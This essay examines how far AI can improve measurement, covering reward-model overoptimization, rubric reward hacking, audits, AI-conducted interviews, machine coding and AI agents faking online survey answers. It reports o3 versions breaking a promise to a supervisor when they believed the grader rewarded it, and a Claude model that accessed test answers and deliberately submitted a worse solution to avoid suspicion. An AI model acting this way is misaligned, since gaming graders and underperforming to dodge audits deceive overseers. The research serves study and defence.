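| Scale | Yes | Yes for tests | Poor, since each diet needs many volunteers | Very poor, since each reform needs many schools |
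| Low noise | Almost no noise | Fair, but tests miss some bugs | Poor, since people stray from diets | Poor, since schools and year groups differ |
| Continuous reward | No, a proof is valid or not | Partly, such as the share of tests passed | Yes, such as blood pressure | Only after people agree how to weigh the goals |

The proof does worst on continuous reward, but Wei points out that a trainer can get around this by averaging results over many problems. The diet is hard to check mostly for practical reasons. In Wei's example of eating only bison and broccoli, it would take years to find out whether a diet proposed in a moment benefits people in general. The school reform is hard to check for the same reasons and also lacks an agreed standard of success.

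Preparation can make a task easier to check. A mathematics competition becomes trivial to mark once someone has written the answer key, and good test cases let a programmer check code without reading it line by line. Much of what optimists propose is preparation of this kind for social outcomes. For a diet, that might mean finding a blood test that reliably predicts heart disease.

### Every check is also a training signal

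Wei observes that being able to verify solutions is equivalent to being able to build a reinforcement learning environment, since the check can supply the reward. An advance in measurement can therefore also improve optimization, which weakens the hope that measurement will catch up.

A slow and expensive check is partly exempt. In the earlier worked example, checking a year of tutoring cost 125. A school needs only one such check, but a developer who wanted to train an AI tutor on the results might need a million, at a cost of 125 million, and would have to wait a year for each round. Suppose AI could use a pupil's conversation to estimate how much the pupil has learned, at a cost of 0.01 per estimate. The school could then check its tutor every day, but the developer could also buy a million estimates for 10,000. The old check was held out from training because nobody could afford to train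 on it, but the new one will stay held out only if someone deliberately keeps it from the developer.

This hardly matters for Lean, since a system trained against a sound proof checker gets better at proving theorems. In the tutor's case, the estimate is a proxy for learning, so a tutor trained on it will get better at whatever makes pupils sound as if they have learned. Some of that will be real learning.

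### Wentworth's fridge

Wentworth and Christiano have the best-known dispute about how far the asymmetry extends. Christiano described how proxies could fail, but he is the more optimistic of the two about checking. He has summarised his view as "verification is easier than generation", and he expects that people will be able to delegate much of the work of making AI safe to AI. In 2024 Wentworth called this disagreement his best guess at the main difference between their views of AI.

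Wentworth's evidence came from objects in his home, such as his keyboard, desk chair and food containers. If he picked one at random and researched it in depth, he expected that he would usually find a flaw he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. A badly placed screen, for example, makes people's necks sore hours later, and many never connect the two. Because buyers do not notice such flaws, manufacturers gain little by fixing them. Wentworth expects work that people delegate to AI to go wrong in the same way.

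He also imagines shopping for the fridge that is best for him by his long-term values. He cannot write down a test that only the best fridge would pass. If an AI gave him a formal proof that a certain model was best, he could check the logic but not whether its assumptions about his values were right. This is specification risk again, but here there is no library of vetted definitions like Mathlib to reduce it. One commenter objected that computational complexity is beside the point here, since the shopper's problem is that he has no idea what to compute, not that he lacks computing power.

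The most important reply was that Wentworth had argued against the claim that verification is easy, when the claim at issue was only that verification is easier than generation. Suppose that designing a fridge takes 10,000 hours and finding all its flaws takes 500. Checking is then 20 times easier than designing, although no shopper will spend 500 hours on it. A shopper who buys a slightly flawed fridge is still far better off than one who tries to build a fridge. On this view, hidden flaws count against delegation only if making a better product from scratch would be easier than noticing what is wrong with the existing one.

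This reply is right about fridges and explains why people delegate so much, but it does not show that the results are good enough when mistakes are serious. Wentworth answered that a single hard-to-verify property of an AI system is enough to block the plan of delegating safety work to AI, if people's survival depends on that property. For measurement, too, it is not enough that checking is easier than producing. If a school cannot afford to evaluate its tutors, it does not help that building them would have cost more.

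Defenders of the asymmetry also argue that people can have help finding flaws. A security hole in a large program is hard to find, but usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out, if necessary by using it to break in. One AI could therefore look for flaws in another's work, and people could judge each report. Wentworth doubted that the lack of known counterexamples proved much, since people would mostly fail to notice flaws that were hard to verify. Defenders suggested testing the idea in cases where the truth eventually comes out, as it does when someone attacks the software. A commenter added that confirming one flaw after another never establishes that none remain. Showing that none remain requires a claim about every possible input, which is why formal proof is so valuable where people can get it.

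### The air conditioner

The dispute led to an experiment. A portable air conditioner with one hose uses air from the room to carry heat outside, so warm air leaks in to replace it. A second hose avoids this by drawing in outdoor air to carry the heat away. Wentworth argued that buyers would gladly pay for the second hose if they understood the problem. They could not learn about it from the official energy rating because 80% of the rating's weight fell on conditions in which the outdoor air was only 3°F warmer than the room, as his *Preregistration* of the test in April 2022 pointed out.

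Wentworth taped a cardboard second hose to his own air conditioner and hung thermometers around the room. He had announced in advance that he would measure the difference between the outdoor and indoor temperatures. He predicted that the second hose would increase this difference by at least 50%, and Christiano predicted 33–43%. Wentworth reported in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022) that it rose by 10% with the fan on low and 19% with the fan on high.

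Both men's predictions were wrong, and a control run with the machine off suggested why. The room still stayed 13.1°F cooler than the outdoors, perhaps because neighbouring rooms were cool, so most of the temperature difference was not due to the machine. Compared with the control run, the machine on high cooled the room by 2.6°F with one hose and 5.1°F with two, roughly the doubling Wentworth had expected. He warned readers to be suspicious of this analysis because he had not planned it in advance.

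A commenter was unpersuaded for a different reason. On a day of about 86°F, the one-hose machine had cooled the room to about 66°F, colder than most people want, so it had done its job. Shoppers who wanted two hoses could already buy such a model. Christiano thought Wentworth had misunderstood what many buyers wanted and overstated the problem.

This was surprisingly hard to check. The question concerned a cheap appliance and simple physics, and nobody was trying to cheat, but the measure chosen in advance mostly captured something else. A second measurement exposed the error the same day, which supports the optimists. But better thermometers would not have settled whether a room at 66°F was good enough.

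### Why outcomes in the world are harder to check

The air conditioner's result was known within hours. For most policies the delay is much longer, and AI can remove only the part of it that people cause. If the effects of a school reform take ten years to appear and another year to analyse, faster analysis saves at most one year. AI can also provide forecasts to use in place of the delayed result.

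Another obstacle is that evaluators can't observe the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the action. Exam results that rise after a reform might have risen anyway. Wentworth gives the example of a product that works only if all 100 workers do their part correctly. When it fails, none of them can tell from the failure whether their own part was to blame.

Researchers deal with this by comparing groups chosen at random, but they need a lot of data. Suppose they want an 80% chance of detecting an average improvement of a tenth of a standard deviation, at the usual 5% significance level. If they could assign pupils individually, they would need about 1,570 in each group. But a reform usually applies to whole schools, and pupils at the same school tend to have similar scores. If 15% of the variation in scores lies between schools and each school tests 100 pupils, they would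 need about 250 schools in each group. AI could mark the tests cheaply, but that wouldn't reduce the number of schools needed. It could help more by predicting scores from earlier records, which would leave less variation unexplained. If the predictions accounted for 60% of the variation, both between schools and within them, about 100 schools in each group would be enough.

AI can probably help most with effects that nobody thought to look for. It can read thousands of open-ended complaints, compare records that no official has time to compare, and suggest what might be going wrong. People then have the easier task of confirming a specific problem, as with the security holes. The search also produces false alarms. If a system tests 1,000 unrelated indicators at the 5% level, about 50 will appear to change even if the reform did nothing. And the search works only on what somebody has recorded.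 If no one asks pupils whether they still read for pleasure, an AI searching exam results will not discover that they have stopped.

Disagreement about what counts as good is the obstacle AI can do least about. Suppose a reform raises mathematics scores by 10 points and lowers pupils' enjoyment of school by 5, on comparable scales. Someone who weights the two equally will score the reform at +2.5, while someone who weights mathematics at 30% and enjoyment at 70% will score it at −0.5. AI could ask every parent which weights they prefer and show them the consequences of each choice, and some might change their minds. But if these two kept their weights, they would reach opposite verdicts from the same perfectly accurate measurements, and any weights an AI system picked for them would favor one side.

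## How much optimization a better measure can withstand

Developers can train a system on any check that takes few resources to run, so it matters how strongly the system can optimize for a measure before the real results get worse, and how much more strongly it can do so once the measure improves. Researchers have studied this most closely in language models, where they can control both the measure and the amount of optimization.

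### The experiments with a "gold" reward

Developers often train language models against a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers they would prefer. Its score is a proxy for those preferences. Asking people about every answer would cost too much, so it is hard to see when the proxy fails. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this problem by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treating its scores as the truth. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and trained much smaller proxy models on the labels. They then optimized against the proxies and could check the gold score at every stage.

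Their simplest method was best-of-n. The language model writes n answers, and the one with the highest proxy score wins. They measured the pressure by the KL divergence, which expresses how far selection has moved the system's output from what it would otherwise produce. For best-of-n it is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

using natural logarithms and a unit called the nat. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

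R(d) = d(α − βd).

α is the rate at which true quality improves at first, and β is the rate at which the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/2β. It returns to zero at d = α/β, and beyond that point the selected answer is worse on average than a random one. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

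Suppose the gold score peaks at n = 100 candidates. The KL divergence is then 4.61 − 0.99 = 3.62, so d is 1.90. If a better measure halves β and leaves α unchanged, the d at which the gold score peaks doubles to 3.80, and the KL divergence quadruples to 14.5, which corresponds to about 5 million candidates. The highest achievable gold score, α²/4β, also doubles. Searching 5 million candidates with the old measure would erase the entire gain, because the old curve returns to zero at d = 3.80.

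This is encouraging for optimists, because making the measure twice as good allows a search 50,000 times as wide. But best-of-n applies optimization pressure slowly. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before true results began to fall, and best-of-n would need around 60,000 candidates to get that far.

### The price of a better measure

Halving β is also expensive. In the 2022 experiments α and β changed only roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size, and the effect of more data was less regular. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out the effect of data using newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and they varied the number of labelled comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. In a simplified setting where true quality follows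 a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, they proved that optimization cannot improve average quality by more than about

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(pM))),

where K is the KL divergence and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. Once K exceeds log(pM), further optimization gains nothing and may do harm. In the experiments the best gold score closely followed √(log M), even when noise reversed a third of the labels.

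The KL divergence of best-of-n is close to log n − 1, so under this bound the safe number of candidates grows at best in proportion to the number of comparisons. Moving the peak from 100 candidates to 5 million would take about 50,000 times as much ground truth, which offsets most of the benefit of the halved β. The gain from more data is also modest, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues have yet to test the law with human preferences, or with comparisons chosen during training, which might get more out of the same amount of data.

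True quality does not always rise before it falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so no amount of selection on it does harm. Other errors can reduce quality from the start. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), the accuracy of a model being trained for legal reasoning fell from 50% to 33% on 84 held-out examples between steps 15 and 45, while its proxy score rose. The KL divergence was still below 0.01, so keeping it small does not guarantee that accuracy will hold.

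### Stronger graders in 2026

Many developers now have a language model grade answers against a rubric, a checklist written for each question. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific questions with either a weak grader or a strong one. They kept three leading models from different companies out of training and used them as a panel to check the results. On medical questions, the weak grader agreed with the panel on 83% of checklist items and the strong grader on 92%.

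In this case the better measure withstood more optimization, as the optimist would expect. Among the medical items that the weak grader had newly begun to credit, the share that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong grader, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end.

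The panel then compared whole answers from before and after training with the strong grader. With the checklist in hand, its members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical questions. Without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the weight in the checklists went to things an answer should contain, and very little to things it should avoid. A more careful grader could not have fixed this, because the fault lay in the checklist. (The panel consists of AI models too, although its agreement with human experts was about as good as the experts' agreement with one another.)

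### What the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this kind of failure mathematically. In its example, the designers of an online content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four numbers cannot add up to more than 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

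The table follows the example from a hypothetical start at 4.5 on every attribute, assuming that none can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| Spare resources used up | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 10.9 | 19.9 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

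At first the system uses spare resources and everyone gains. After that, it can raise the proxy only by taking resources from diversity and well-being, and it does so until both reach zero. Greater accuracy would not help, because the proxy already measures revenue and engagement perfectly. Adding diversity to the proxy raises the final value to 17.3, but this is still below the starting point because well-being still falls to zero.

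Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. They also give a condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough. The philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition rules out any case where there is a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies plainly fail in such cases too. Where a missing attribute cannot fall far, optimizing the proxy may leave people better off than before. If the example started at 4 on every attribute, for a total of 16, optimizing a proxy with three of the four would raise the total.

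Neth proposes a simpler condition: some unmeasured attribute matters so much that every possible world in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one. The example meets this condition when it starts at 4.5 but not when it starts at 4. To apply the condition to a real policy, people would have to ask whether their statistics leave out anything they could not do without, whatever they got in return.

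### Changing the proxy in time

In the example, people could stop the system when the true value reached 19.9 and give it a new proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that repeating this can keep improving the true value. At each step, the proxy should contain the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. If the system can also hold everything outside the proxy constant, pairing the most valuable attribute with the least valuable one eventually leads to the best possible state, which here is 5 on each attribute, for a total of 20.

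The guarantee depends on how fast the system changes the world, because each proxy is reliable only near the state for which people chose it. People have to review the proxy before the system moves too far from that state, so if the system starts changing the world ten times as fast, they have to review the proxy ten times as often. This makes precise the idea that measurement must keep pace. The guarantee also assumes that the system does not waste resources or interfere with the reviews.

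Neth objects that choosing the new proxy means measuring every attribute, and people use proxies because they cannot do that. The objection is decisive for attributes that nobody can measure at all. It is weaker for those that take a lot of effort to measure, since a school that cannot evaluate its tutors every day may still manage it once a year. Neth suggests optimizing until things seem to be getting worse, then stopping to look for a better proxy, which requires less information. But people then need some sense of whether things are getting worse, and the optimization must not have distorted that sense.

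### Rare but enormous errors

Average accuracy can also be a poor guide to how much optimization a measure can withstand. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a proxy equal to the true value plus an error. If the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are not vanishingly rare, a system can raise its average score without limit while staying very close to its original behaviour and becoming no more useful.

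Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t², so errors above 1,000 occur once in a million outputs. A system that learns to produce them once in a hundred outputs raises its average score by at least 10, at a KL divergence of only about 0.08 nats. If it instead produces errors above 100,000 once in 10,000 outputs, the average rises just as much and the KL divergence drops to about 0.001. If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the first change would require a KL divergence of about 5,000. Halving every error would not remove the danger, because the tail would still be heavy.

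But Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors have light tails and are independent of the true value, loosening the limit on optimization lets the true value rise without bound. Although the two open reward models they tested appeared to have light-tailed errors, they doubt that real errors are independent of the true value. Heavy tails are also common enough outside AI that future measures may well have them. One remedy is to cap the score. With a cap of 20, one absurd output in a hundred adds at most 0.2 to the average score.

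### When the system learns what the grader wants

The models so far treat optimization as a search for high scores. A capable AI system may also form beliefs about its grader, the process that scores it during training, and aim for whatever it thinks the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a "reward-seeking" system behaves just like one that shares their aims.

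Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart. They trained two copies of a model, each on its own set of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. The documents never described how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and received a coding task that required breaking the promise.

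They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version also sided with the grader more often on trivial matters, such as single or double quotation marks in code. How the model handled disputes between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed much less.

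These results come from one training run with mostly short tasks, but they suggest that training against a grader can teach a system to base its behaviour on what it believes the grader will reward. Improving the grader is still worthwhile, because the late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. But its good behaviour then depends on that belief, so high scores are weaker evidence of how it will behave when nobody is grading. Replacing a measure that no longer works may also protect people less, because the system can start optimizing for the new measure as soon as it learns what that measure rewards.

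### Keeping a measure from becoming a target

The panel in the rubric experiments served as a held-out measure. The weak grader's scores rose until the end of training or close to it, even after the panel's scores had peaked, so anyone watching only the weak grader would have had no reason to stop. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a similar check that compares the training grader with a stronger one from another model family every 20 steps. The warning sign is a widening gap between the two graders' scores, since a large but steady gap may only mean that one grader is more lenient.

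A held-out measure, much like a public benchmark, becomes less reliable each time people use it to make a choice. Suppose a developer builds 20 equally good AI tutors and releases the one with the best held-out score. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner's score will be, on average, 5.6 points above the mean of the group, even though the winner is no better than the others. The developer has in effect run best-of-20 on the held-out measure. Testing the winner on new pupils would correct the score, but if the tutor won by exploiting a flaw in the test, giving new pupils the same test would not reveal it.

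Rotation means replacing the measure before a system has learned to exploit it. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training, collecting new comparisons and training a new reward model each time. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but for most methods the gains slowed after the third, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth with every method they tried. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked far better than using only the latest ones, so a new measure should also draw on the data used to build earlier ones.

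Random audits check a small, unpredictable sample against ground truth that is hard to obtain. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, combined audits with rotation, using a strong AI model in place of a human expert. In one version, the expert graded 100 randomly chosen outputs after every 50 training steps, and the researchers rewrote the proxy grader's instructions whenever true quality fell. This recovered about 35% of the improvement that constant expert grading would have produced, and rewrites after the first added little. Retraining the proxy grader on the expert's full written comments worked much better. For Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, it matched constant expert grading with a tenth as many expert samples, which supports the hope that people can repair measures with little expert effort. Ye and Benton also found that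 overoptimization was hard to reverse, so a late audit may reveal damage that a new measure cannot undo.

Audits find common faults more easily than rare ones. If 5% of outputs are faulty, 100 random audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one fault. If the fault appears once in 10,000 outputs, as in the second heavy-tailed example, the chance is 1%, and raising it to 95% would take about 30,000 audits. Each audit needs new cases, since earlier ones may have gone into training. Systems may also learn what makes an auditor suspicious. Højmark and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that one of its Claude Mythos models gained unauthorised access to a test's correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

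## AI interviews and the automated coding of answers

Audits need ground truth, and for many outcomes the closest available is what people say when asked. Researchers used to have to choose between giving thousands of people multiple-choice questions and interviewing a few dozen. A language model can now conduct the interviews and code the answers, so a small team can ask thousands of people open questions within days. This is one of the clearest examples of AI expanding what people can measure. But the model may misinterpret the answers, and some answers may come from other AI models instead of people.

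### How an AI interviewer works

Human interviewers usually work from a topic guide, a list of three to five broad subjects that each start with an open question. Chopra and Haaland (2023), in *Conducting Qualitative Interviews with AI*, gave GPT-4 such a guide and had it ask 395 Americans why they did not invest in the stock market. They recruited the participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay.

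Each person typed answers into a chat window, and separate copies of the model handled different tasks. One checked that each answer belonged in an interview, which stopped people from steering the conversation elsewhere. Another kept a summary of what the person had said. A third wrote follow-up questions, such as asking someone why they felt that shares were like gambling. A fourth moved on to the next subject once the limit on follow-ups was reached. The next question usually appeared in about six seconds. Chopra and Haaland estimate the saving in time and cost at a factor of ten or more.

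Geiecke and Jaravel (2025), in *Conversations at Scale*, used a single model to conduct interviews. Using instructions from sociology, they told the model to let people raise subjects themselves, ask for concrete events instead of abstractions, and try to understand people as they understand themselves. A researcher can change the topic by editing a few lines. Geiecke and Jaravel used the tool to interview 422 French voters one week before the 2024 legislative election, and to ask people about their choice of career and Donald Trump's new policies.

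To count or compare interview answers, researchers first code them by assigning each passage to a category. A model can do this using a codebook, a list of categories with definitions. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) had a model split interviews with Germans about migration into 16,034 passages and sort them into 12 topics and 10 kinds of argument. Trained researchers then checked its work.

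### What people say when they can talk

Geiecke and Jaravel used AI interviews to ask 466 Americans what gave their lives meaning. The interviewees wrote 142% more words than people who answered in ordinary text boxes. They mentioned looking after pets about as often as religion and spirituality, and someone writing a list of survey options could easily have left pets out.

Interviews can also reveal differences between people who score similarly on a questionnaire. On Wuttke and colleagues' 11-point scale, where higher scores mean wanting more restrictions on immigration, supporters of Germany's Social Democrats averaged 5.2 and supporters of the Free Democrats about 6.5. But in the interviews, Social Democrat supporters devoted 19% of their passages to social cohesion, compared with 9% for Free Democrat supporters.

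Longer answers do not always contain more information. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that the research organisation NORC ran with 1,800 Americans in July 2024. The chatbot's follow-up questions made answers more specific and better explained, but no more complete or relevant, and the added words were much like those other people had used. The chatbot ran on a model from the GPT-3 family, so current models may do better. Geiecke and Jaravel cite an experiment by Cuevas and colleagues in which people preferred tailored follow-ups to fixed ones but did not give richer answers to them.

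Trained sociologists judged Geiecke and Jaravel's AI interviews to be about as good as an average human expert could have managed in the same text chat. This comparison favors the AI, because a human interviewer in a text chat can't hear tone of voice or see facial expressions. Sociologists then conducted their own interviews, some face to face, and a separate team that graded these alongside the AI's rated the AI close to the human experts.

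A newer model can be a worse interviewer. When Wuttke and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, the interviewer was less focused and asked too many questions, so they went back to the older model. A statistical office that used AI interviews to track opinion over many years would have to show that changes in the answers were not caused by a change of model.

### Whether the answers are honest

People seem comfortable with an AI interviewer. In Chopra and Haaland's study, 53% said they preferred one to a human, and some of the French voters explained that it would not judge them. This could make people more candid, just as the estimate of domestic abuse in England and Wales was much higher when people answered in confidence. But people can be comfortable without being truthful. The best evidence on honesty comes from a later version of Chopra and Haaland's work in which, according to Geiecke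 and Jaravel, what people said in the interviews predicted their choices in a follow-up survey eight months later. That suggests they meant what they said, although the follow-up was another survey.

Barari and colleagues found a problem with asking respondents to check an AI's coding of their answers. In one version of the NORC survey, the chatbot chose a category for each answer and asked the respondent to confirm it. Respondents confirmed about 95% of its choices, averaged over five kinds of question, while human coders agreed with only about 75%. For preferred news sources, the figures were 93% and 61%. Respondents picked "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, but the coders thought it was right for 10–40% of answers. People tend to say yes, so their agreement is weak evidence that the AI categorized their answers correctly.

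### Who drops out and who is missing

More than 95% of Chopra and Haaland's respondents answered every question, even though they would have been paid without finishing. More people dropped out of other studies. In the NORC experiment, 88 people dropped out of one of the two chatbot versions, compared with 43 for the ordinary survey.

Wuttke and colleagues randomly assigned 1,039 people to AI interviews in which they had to speak, had to type, or could choose between the two, but could use only 571 of the interviews. They could not match about a quarter of the participants' interviews to their survey answers, a problem that better software would fix. Others gave up, especially those who had to speak. Speaking produced an average of 609 words, compared with 300 for typing, but 44% of people had trouble answering by voice, compared with 21% by text. Most people given the choice typed. Even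 among those who finished, many said they would prefer an ordinary survey next time.

All four of these studies recruited people from online panels, whose members are used to answering questions on a screen. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reached far more people, but all of them used Claude. After trying its AI interviewer on 1,250 professionals, Anthropic used it to interview 80,508 users in 159 countries and 70 languages during one week in December 2025. According to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*, Claude also classified the answers, so errors in how it interprets people could affect both the questions and the results.

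A larger sample does not bring in people who avoid AI. Suppose a tenth of adults use a chatbot, and 80% of those users are hopeful about AI, compared with 40% of other adults. The true share of hopeful adults is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 40% = 44%. A survey of chatbot users will give an estimate of about 80%, whether it includes 800 people or 80,000.

### How coding errors become false findings

Coding mistakes do the most harm when they affect some groups more than others. Suppose 24% of young people and 24% of old people mention loneliness, but a model misreads young people's slang and codes 31% of their answers as mentioning it, compared with 25% of old people's. With 50,000 answers from each group, the six-point gap would be statistically significant by any ordinary test, even though the model's errors created all of it.

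Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often coding errors lead to wrong conclusions. They had 18 models repeat 37 coding tasks from published social science, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They treated the conclusions from human labels as correct. Where the human labels showed no effect, GPT-4o's labels showed one 26% of the time. Where they did show an effect, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. Weighting the two kinds of case equally, GPT-4o's overall error rate was 31%. The smallest models were wrong about half the time, compared with about 62% for conclusions picked at random.

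Today's models probably do better than GPT-4o, since larger models generally made fewer errors in the study, though the gains shrank as models grew. But accurate labels did not guarantee correct conclusions. On one task, a model scored 93% for labelling and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Conclusions were also no more likely to be correct on tasks where human coders agreed with one another.

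The danger is greater when someone chooses the model and prompt to get a particular result. With 18 models and five to seven prompts per task, each task had roughly 100 combinations. For 94% of the hypotheses with no true effect, at least one combination produced a significant result. For 68% of the real effects, at least one combination reversed the direction. Choosing among combinations in this way is best-of-n selection applied to a research finding, and readers of the published paper could not detect it. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models and prompts in advance and report the results from all of them.

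### Correcting a large machine-coded sample

A small hand-coded sample can correct a large machine-coded one, an approach known as prediction-powered inference. Suppose a city collects 100,000 answers about daily life, and a model codes 30% of them as mentioning loneliness. City staff pick 500 answers at random and code them by hand without seeing the model's labels. The table compares the two sets of labels.

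| | Staff: lonely | Staff: not lonely | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: lonely | 110 | 45 | 155 |
| Model: not lonely | 10 | 335 | 345 |
| Total | 120 | 380 | 500 |

In this sample, the model finds loneliness in 31% of answers and the staff find it in 24%, so the model's figure is 7 points too high. The model's figure for all 100,000 answers is 30%, and subtracting the 7 points gives 23%.

The uncertainty comes from the 55 answers on which the model and the staff disagree. The model's label minus the staff's label is +1 for 45 answers, −1 for 10 and 0 for the rest, which gives a variance of 0.105. The margin of error, at 95% confidence, is

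1.96 × √(0.105 / 500) = 2.8 percentage points.

The hand-coded answers alone would give 24%, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. To get the margin down to 2.8 points without the model, the staff would have to code about 870 answers instead of 500. If the model disagreed with the staff on only 10 of the 500 answers (8 wrongly marked as lonely and 2 missed), using it with those 500 would give the same margin as hand-coding about 4,600 answers without it.

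AI therefore makes each hand-coded answer more valuable, but the staff still need to code some answers by hand. Another million machine-coded answers would not reduce the margin of error, and halving it would take four times as many hand-coded ones. To compare young and old people, the staff would need to estimate the model's error separately for each group. The correction works however biased the model is, as long as the staff choose their sample at random. If they coded only the answers that looked difficult, they would have to adjust for that selection.

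Baumann and colleagues tested two related methods. The better one reduced false positives to about the intended 5% with as few as 100 hand-coded answers. But compared with simply mixing human and machine labels, these corrections could raise the share of real effects missed by as much as 60 percentage points. Some of this increase is unavoidable, because a small sample cannot support many confident conclusions. On average, using 1,000 hand-coded answers and no machine labels worked best, with an error rate of about 20%. As models become more accurate, combining human and machine labels, as in the example, should become more worthwhile.

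### Answers that no person gave

Hand-coding can't reveal that an answer is fake, because even a careful coder records its content as given. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that could complete online surveys by itself. It used OpenAI's o4-mini and a prompt of about 500 words. For each survey, it used an invented age, education, income and home state, and kept its earlier answers in memory. It typed one key at a time and made plausible typing errors.

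The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of attention checks, which are questions that researchers include to catch careless respondents. When a question told humans to type 17 and AI systems to type the first five digits of pi, the agent always typed 17. It also adjusted how much it seemed to know to fit the education it claimed, naming 30% of US state capitals correctly when it posed as someone who had not finished high school and 96% when it posed as someone with a postgraduate degree.

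Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that finishing one survey is far easier than surviving on a managed panel. An agent would need an account with a believable history, and it would have to get past checks on its device and its behaviour across many surveys. They also accuse Westwood of lumping together agents that work alone and people who use AI to help with their answers. (One of them works for Prolific, and another used to advise it. The journal PNAS, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected their reply.)

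Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, have since looked for AI agents in practice. They gave a survey with 12 detection tests to 893 participants on seven platforms, and to 211 people in person to see which tests humans often fail. Five tests worked well, including one that looked for unusual typing rhythms and two that used instructions in transparent text, which software reads but people do not see. Only 2.4% of the in-person participants failed any of the five. Online, the share ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

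If the tests caught every agent and wrongly flagged 2.4% of humans, about 3.7% of the Prolific respondents would have been agents. The true figure could be lower, because people who paste in text or look up answers can also fail the tests, and the gap between Prolific and the in-person group could be due to chance. It could also be higher if some agents passed. A study covered in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* concluded that chatbots were not yet entering online survey data, though two of its authors work for Prolific. Some respondents who look like bots are people. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a global trade in which people fake their eligibility for surveys to earn money.

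Zhang and colleagues also asked an expert who knew all the tests to build an agent that could pass them. The tests never caught the agent, but it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. That gap protects researchers from people who use agents to make money, at least until agents get cheaper to run. If the cost halved every year, it would fall below $1 in three years.

It gives much less protection against someone who wants to change the result. Suppose 1,000 people answer a poll and are evenly split between two candidates. If 50 agents replaced 25 respondents from each side and all backed the same candidate, that candidate would lead 52.5% to 47.5%. At $6.23 each, the agents would cost about $310. Getting 50 accounts onto the panel would be harder, which is why Rothschild and colleagues' point about managed panels matters.

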